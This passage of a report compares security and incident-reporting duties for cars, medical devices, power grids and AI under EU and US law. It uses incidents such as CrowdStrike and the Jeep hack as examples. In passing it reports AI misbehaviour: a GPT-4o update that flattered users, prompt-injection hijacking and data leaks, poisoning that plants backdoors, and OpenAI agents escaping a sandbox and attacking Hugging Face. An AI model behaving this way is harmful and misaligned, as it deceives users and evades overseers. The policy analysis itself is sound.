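By the rule of three, checking the network's error rate takes 30,000 hours and checking the monitor takes 300,000 simulated errors. Both are feasible, unlike three billion hours of testing. But the simulated errors have to resemble the ones the network makes, and the monitor must not have the same blind spots as the network. A monitor that used the same camera might miss the errors that matter most. EASA therefore says manufacturers may have to show that the monitor is sufficiently independent of the AI. It also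 doesn't let them use a monitor to make up for an incomplete safety or security assessment.

The chlorine pump's separate cutoff and a robot's independent speed limit work in much the same way. CaMeL also uses ordinary software to check each action that a language model proposes. Monitors work well when engineers can define danger in simple terms, such as being more than a certain distance from the runway's center. It is much harder to write a rule that recognizes when an email reveals something it shouldn't. An email assistant's backup is usually to refuse the action or ask the user, who may approve it without reading. EASA similarly writes about pilots and controllers that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

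### Most critical software doesn't meet aviation standards

Judging AI only against aircraft controls would be unfair, because hospitals, banks and airline booking systems run largely on ordinary commercial software that nobody has traced line by line. A failure in July 2024 showed that such software can do serious damage even when no AI or attacker is involved.

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs inside the core of Windows, where a fault can crash the whole computer. On July 19, the company sent out new data for detecting attacks. The data required the program to check a 21st value in a list, but the program had supplied only 20. The program tried to read memory beyond the end of the list, which crashed Windows. Microsoft estimated that the update disabled 8.5 million Windows machines, less than 1% of the total. Delta Air Lines alone canceled about 7,000 flights, although nothing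 was wrong with its planes.

CrowdStrike had tested the program and checked the new data with automated software, but the checker was also faulty. Earlier updates caused no trouble because they accepted anything as the 21st value, so the program never had to read it. A test that required a specific value there would have exposed the mistake.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, many machines were crashing each time they started and couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair them one at a time. The company normally released new versions of the program in stages but had sent this kind of data to everyone at once. It has since begun releasing the data in stages too.

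### Updating a program and updating a model

In a staged rollout, a company sends an update to a small group of machines first and stops if something goes wrong. A group of ten would have revealed the CrowdStrike fault. Rarer faults require larger groups. By the rule of three, a group of 3,000 machines has about a 95% chance of revealing a fault that affects one machine in 1,000.

AI providers can release a new model in stages too, by first sending it a small share of their users' requests. But problems with a model can be harder to notice than a crashed computer, because a model that gives slightly worse answers, or has become easier to hijack, may look fine. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company's tests had looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version, though some of its expert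 testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release, following public complaints.

That withdrawal was much easier than CrowdStrike's. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can switch back to the old weights without touching anyone's computer. It can't do this for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Switching back won't recover data that an agent has leaked or undo payments it has made.

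Models fall furthest short of ordinary software in how reliably they can be patched. CrowdStrike's engineers could add a check on the length of the list and be fairly sure what else it would affect. To make a model resist a new attack, an AI company usually has to train it on more examples, and Zorz reported that this can make the model easier to hijack. The company can repeat all its tests after each change, but they cover only a sample of what the model might do.

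AI companies can avoid some of this uncertainty by fixing the ordinary software around the model, as Microsoft did after EchoLeak. The more an assistant's security depends on this software, the more its developers can use methods that already work for other programs.

Updates on a provider's servers have a drawback for customers who need stable behavior. A hospital might spend months testing an assistant, only for the provider to replace the model behind it. An airline doesn't face this problem with its flight controls, because the manufacturer can't change approved software without getting it approved again. Some AI providers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which keeps earlier test results relevant. But those customers also keep that version's weaknesses until they upgrade, and providers eventually retire old versions.

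## Legal security duties for cars, medical devices, power grids and AI

Governments set security rules for cars, medical devices and power grids, though few regulators examine software as closely as aviation authorities do. These security rules make particular companies responsible for preventing attacks, watching for new ones and fixing flaws. Laws on AI security are newer and cover some AI systems much better than others.

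### Cars after the Jeep hack

In 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took over a 2014 Jeep Cherokee through a flaw in Uconnect, its internet-connected entertainment system. They could stop the engine and disable the brakes, according to SecurityWeek. *Jeep Hack* (Matthews, 2015) reported that Fiat Chrysler was recalling about 1.4 million vehicles under government pressure. The company called the recall voluntary and said it knew of no injuries or accidents from the flaw (Canadian Manufacturing, *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles due to hacking vulnerability*).

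The US had no law specifically on car hacking, so the recall relied on general vehicle safety law. In its notice *Important Safety Recall R40 / NHTSA 15V-461*, FCA US told owners of another affected model that the risk of unauthorized access was a safety defect because it could lead to a crash.

Many other countries now require protection against hacking before a car goes on sale. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the current text of a United Nations rule that took effect in 2021, a manufacturer has to pass two checks:

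1. A government authority examines the company's procedures for finding and handling security risks. If they are good enough, it issues a certificate that lasts up to three years.
2. The authority then examines each type of vehicle. The manufacturer must assess the risks, including those from suppliers, add protections and test them. The authority reviews the documents and has a vehicle tested, concentrating on the highest risks.

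After the sale, the manufacturer must monitor cars on the road for attacks, deal with serious threats "within a reasonable timeframe" and report to the authority at least once a year. The manufacturer's procedures must cover a model until the last car is off the road. The regulation sets no fines and no deadline for reporting a particular attack, but the authority can withdraw its approval, which a manufacturer needs to keep selling the model.

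VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from a company that sells car security products, says that UN R155 has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026. Resillion's *What is UN 155?* says that neither the US nor China has signed up to it, though their carmakers must comply to sell in Europe.

The regulation's list of threats consists mainly of conventional attacks, such as tampered software updates and stolen encryption keys. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", which could include a printed sign that fools the model driving the car.

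The UK Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval, so they have to pass security requirements on to their suppliers. A carmaker that built a commercial language model into its cars would need the model's developer to cooperate. That may be difficult if the carmaker is one of thousands of customers and can't inspect the model.

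### Medical devices and their lists of components

In the US, section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. It took effect on March 29, 2023 (Won and Shapiro, 2023, *It's the Law Now*). In guidance from February 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts any device with Bluetooth or a USB port as able to connect to the internet, even if the manufacturer never meant it to go online.

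The U.S. Code section *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* requires a manufacturer seeking permission to sell a medical device to submit a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the sale. The manufacturer must also submit a software bill of materials, which lists the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones. When someone finds a flaw in a common component, a hospital with these lists can look up which of its machines contain it.

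Such a list would reveal less about an AI model, because it could give the model's name and version but couldn't show whether 250 poisoned documents had created a backdoor in it.

The FDA can keep an insecure device off the market. Its guidance gives the example of software that sounds alarms at a hospital's nursing station but lacks the encryption to resist a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer can't show that the alarms would still be accurate, the FDA would probably refuse to clear the product.

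Once a device is on sale, the manufacturer must release patches for known flaws on a regular schedule, and for critical ones "as soon as possible". Section 524B sets no deadline for reporting an attack, but the FDA's general rules usually give manufacturers 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause either. The section sets no fine, but Congress made violating it a prohibited act, so the government can ask a court to stop sales or seize devices.

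The guidance has a weakness when applied to AI. It lists algorithm changes among those unlikely to affect security, provided the software's structure and connections stay the same. That is reasonable for many ordinary programs, but retraining a neural network can make it easier to hijack without changing either. A reviewer could still ask about this, because the FDA says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change.

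### Power grids

The Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the North American power grid are mandatory. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and in the US the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. They apply to the companies that run the grid and not to the makers of their equipment, so the equipment doesn't need approval before sale.

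The standards classify computer systems as high, medium or low impact by how much damage their failure could do to the grid. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) notes that most systems are low impact and therefore have fewer requirements.

Operators of the more important systems must check for new security patches at least every 35 days. They must then either install each patch or write a plan for reducing the risk another way, as Rosemond explains in *Security Patch Management*. The second option matters because a utility may not be able to restart a control system without interrupting the power supply. These operators must also report an attack within one hour of determining that it is serious enough to report.

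The maximum penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. A single violation that lasted 30 days could therefore cost

30 × $1,584,648 ≈ $47.5 million.

Actual penalties are usually much smaller. In 2019, NERC fined one company $10 million for 127 violations.

Low-impact systems can still be dangerous if someone attacks many of them at once, much as 100,000 hijacked water heaters could strain the grid. In March 2026, FERC approved stronger rules that require operators of these systems to verify the identity of remote users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. Two members of the public objected that the rules require operators to detect intruders but set no deadline for responding to them. FERC replied that operators must already have response plans, and left deadlines to be addressed in later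 guidance.

New standards take years to come into force. NERC submitted another set of revisions in July 2024 that will take effect in 2028, according to the Troutman Energy Report (2026). NERC is also reviewing its standards in light of newer risks, including AI. In a separate rule, FERC gave NERC 18 months to strengthen the requirements on suppliers.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is the broadest binding law on AI security. Article 15 requires "high-risk" AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their behavior or output. Where appropriate, their developers must have measures against:

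- data poisoning
- tampering with pre-trained components
- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model.

The list doesn't name prompt injection. It describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make a model err, which could include a planted instruction, and the general duty to resist outsiders probably covers other forms of prompt injection.

Before selling a high-risk system, the developer must check that it meets the Act's requirements. Most developers can do this themselves, though some biometric systems need an outside assessor. After a serious incident, the developer normally has 15 days to notify the authorities, or two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

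The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its purpose. The CV-screening model in David C's example would count because the Act lists recruitment, and so would AI used as a safety component in a water supply. A home assistant that reads email and controls the windows normally would not, although hijacking it could do more harm than hijacking the CV-screening model. Cars and aircraft remain under their own rules, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly.

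These requirements were due to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry. The changes didn't suspend anything already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to them.

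The law firm Cobalt notes that the Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026. These include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system, but that disclosure does not protect what they type into it.

### Duties for the largest models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever customers use the models for. The strictest cover models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model that took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For the largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiment, that comes to

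6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²²,

so a model would need about 500 times as much computation to reach the threshold.

Developers of models above the threshold must test them against attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the model and the computers it runs on, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for these reports, such as five days for a serious security breach involving the model. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties are binding, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

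These rules mainly address stolen weights and dangerous models. They would do little for someone whose conversation leaked from a hosting company. Together AI, for example, hosts models that other companies developed, and merely running a model doesn't legally make a company its developer.

It is also unclear how well the rules would handle another attack like the one on Hugging Face. They apply to models that a company makes available in the EU, and the Act exempts much research and testing before release. The unreleased research model behind most of the attack could therefore be exempt, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which some of the agents used, might be covered because it was already on sale.

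### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks, whether or not it contains AI. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents.

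The other requirements start on December 11, 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, keep a list of software components and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act excludes most cars and medical devices because they have their own rules.

A chatbot that people use only through a website generally falls outside the Act, which covers products and not stand-alone online services. A downloaded app is a product, and the Act also covers the online service behind it if the app needs that service to work and the app's manufacturer is responsible for the service. The same chatbot could therefore be covered as a phone app but not in a browser. If the app sends prompts to another company's model, the manufacturer must choose that supplier carefully, but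 the supplier's servers may not be covered.

The Act treats virtual assistants for smart homes as more important than most products. Their manufacturers must either follow approved technical standards in full or have an outside body assess the product. These rules could well apply to an assistant that opens windows, as Gemini did.

The reporting duty would not have applied to EchoLeak even if Copilot is covered, because there was no sign that attackers had used the flaw. Limiting the duty to exploited flaws keeps the number of reports manageable, but a manufacturer may never learn of a theft that leaves as little trace as one using EchoLeak would have.

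### Standards, state laws and promises

Several other measures deal with AI security more directly, but only the state laws are binding:

- ETSI, a European standards body, has published a baseline standard for AI security, EN 304 223. It is voluntary. Its 13 principles run from a system's design to its retirement, and it discusses both data poisoning and indirect prompt injection.
- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing control overlays for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security measures to particular systems, such as a single agent or a group of agents. Private companies can use them voluntarily.
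- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding on developers of the most powerful models. They must publish their safety plans and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- Illinois' SB 315 is also binding and provides for audits from 2028.
- In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

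The ETSI standard and the NIST overlays describe the dangers in AI assistants better than most of the laws do. A customer can make the standard and the overlays binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract. That works for a large bank or a government department, but not for someone who signs up for a chatbot online.

California's law leaves out many of the incidents described above. It covers the theft of model weights only if the theft leads to death or injury, and it doesn't cover the theft of customers' prompts.

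### How the duties compare

The table includes only binding rules. The last column describes a general assistant that someone in the EU uses through a website.

| | Cars (UN Regulation 155) | Medical devices (US) | Power grid (US) | High-risk AI (EU, from December 2027) | Hosted assistant (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | Yes, by a government authority | Yes, by the FDA for most connected devices | None | Usually the developer's own assessment | None |
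| Component list | No set format, but suppliers' risks must be assessed | Required | None | Records of outside models and tools | None |
| Duty to patch | Within a "reasonable timeframe" | Regular schedule, faster for critical flaws | Check every 35 days, then patch or reduce the risk | Must correct a system that breaks the rules | No specific duty |
| Incident deadline | None, but a yearly report | Usually 30 days under general rules | 1 hour for important systems | 2 to 15 days | 72 hours if personal data leaks |
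| Independent audit | Authority checks the company and has a vehicle tested | FDA reviews and inspections | Regional bodies audit operators | Some biometric systems | None |
| Liability | Product liability law | Product liability law, with limits for some devices | Varies by state | EU product liability law | EU product liability law |

The 72-hour deadline for hosted assistants comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which requires companies to tell regulators about most leaks of personal data. A leak of only a company's source code would not trigger the deadline.

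The EU's new liability law applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product even when people use it online. Someone injured by defective AI will not have to prove that the company was careless. The law covers injury, damage to property and lost personal files, but people cannot claim for a leak of private information alone.

Words like "reasonable" leave companies a lot of room to argue. A regulator could call the five-month repair of EchoLeak unreasonable, and Microsoft could reply that the flaw was new. The grid's 35-day rule avoids this argument, but it works only because someone else has already written the patch.

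### Whether AI needs binding rules of its own

The main argument against new rules is that existing law covers products that contain AI. The Jeep recall shows how this can work, since regulators didn't need a law about hacking to treat a hackable car as defective. They could treat a car that obeys a stranger's sign the same way. The FDA can also reject a device whose AI is too easy to deceive, and its staff know much more about hospital alarms than a general AI regulator would.

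Existing law also applies to some hosted services. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that promises zero data retention and then stores prompts. Under the GDPR, a company that hands over personal data for processing must approve any further company that handles it. Dragos found hundreds of routes through systems it couldn't identify, which would be hard to reconcile with that rule if the prompts contained Europeans' personal data.

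Opponents of new rules can also point out that lawmakers are slow. Some grid standards will take almost four years to get from proposal to use, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI before they applied. A detailed rule about today's assistants could be out of date before it took effect.

The argument for new rules is that general-purpose agents don't belong to any one sector. The same agent may read a company's mail, write its software and operate its heating, but no regulator approves agents the way the FDA approves infusion pumps. Sector regulators also deal with the company that sells the finished product, and that company often can't examine or repair the model inside it. If a model has a backdoor, hundreds of manufacturers that use it could each assess their own product and all miss the backdoor.

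Agents can also harm people who never bought them. Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents, and the agents were not part of a product that a sector regulator oversees. Criminal law and lawsuits may apply after the harm, but neither requires a developer to contain its agents in advance.

Existing law seems adequate for AI inside a car or medical device, as long as regulators make manufacturers test for attacks on both the model and the software around it. The law is much weaker for hosted agents. Relying on recalls also has limits. In the Jeep case, the US government acted only after researchers had taken over a car, whereas UN Regulation 155 requires a security check before cars are sold.

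Approval before sale would be hard to extend to general-purpose agents, because no test can yet show that a model will resist attackers who adapt. An official certificate might even lead companies to give an agent more access than it should have. Rules about access, records and reporting don't depend on such a test, because a regulator can check whether an agent had the password to a live database, or whether a company reported a breach within three days.

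The definition of an incident would matter as much as the deadline. OpenAI's agents first escaped onto the internet in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A rule covering any escape from a sandbox would have required a report of that escape, but a rule covering only death, injury or stolen personal data would not. The broader rule would also produce many reports of harmless escapes.
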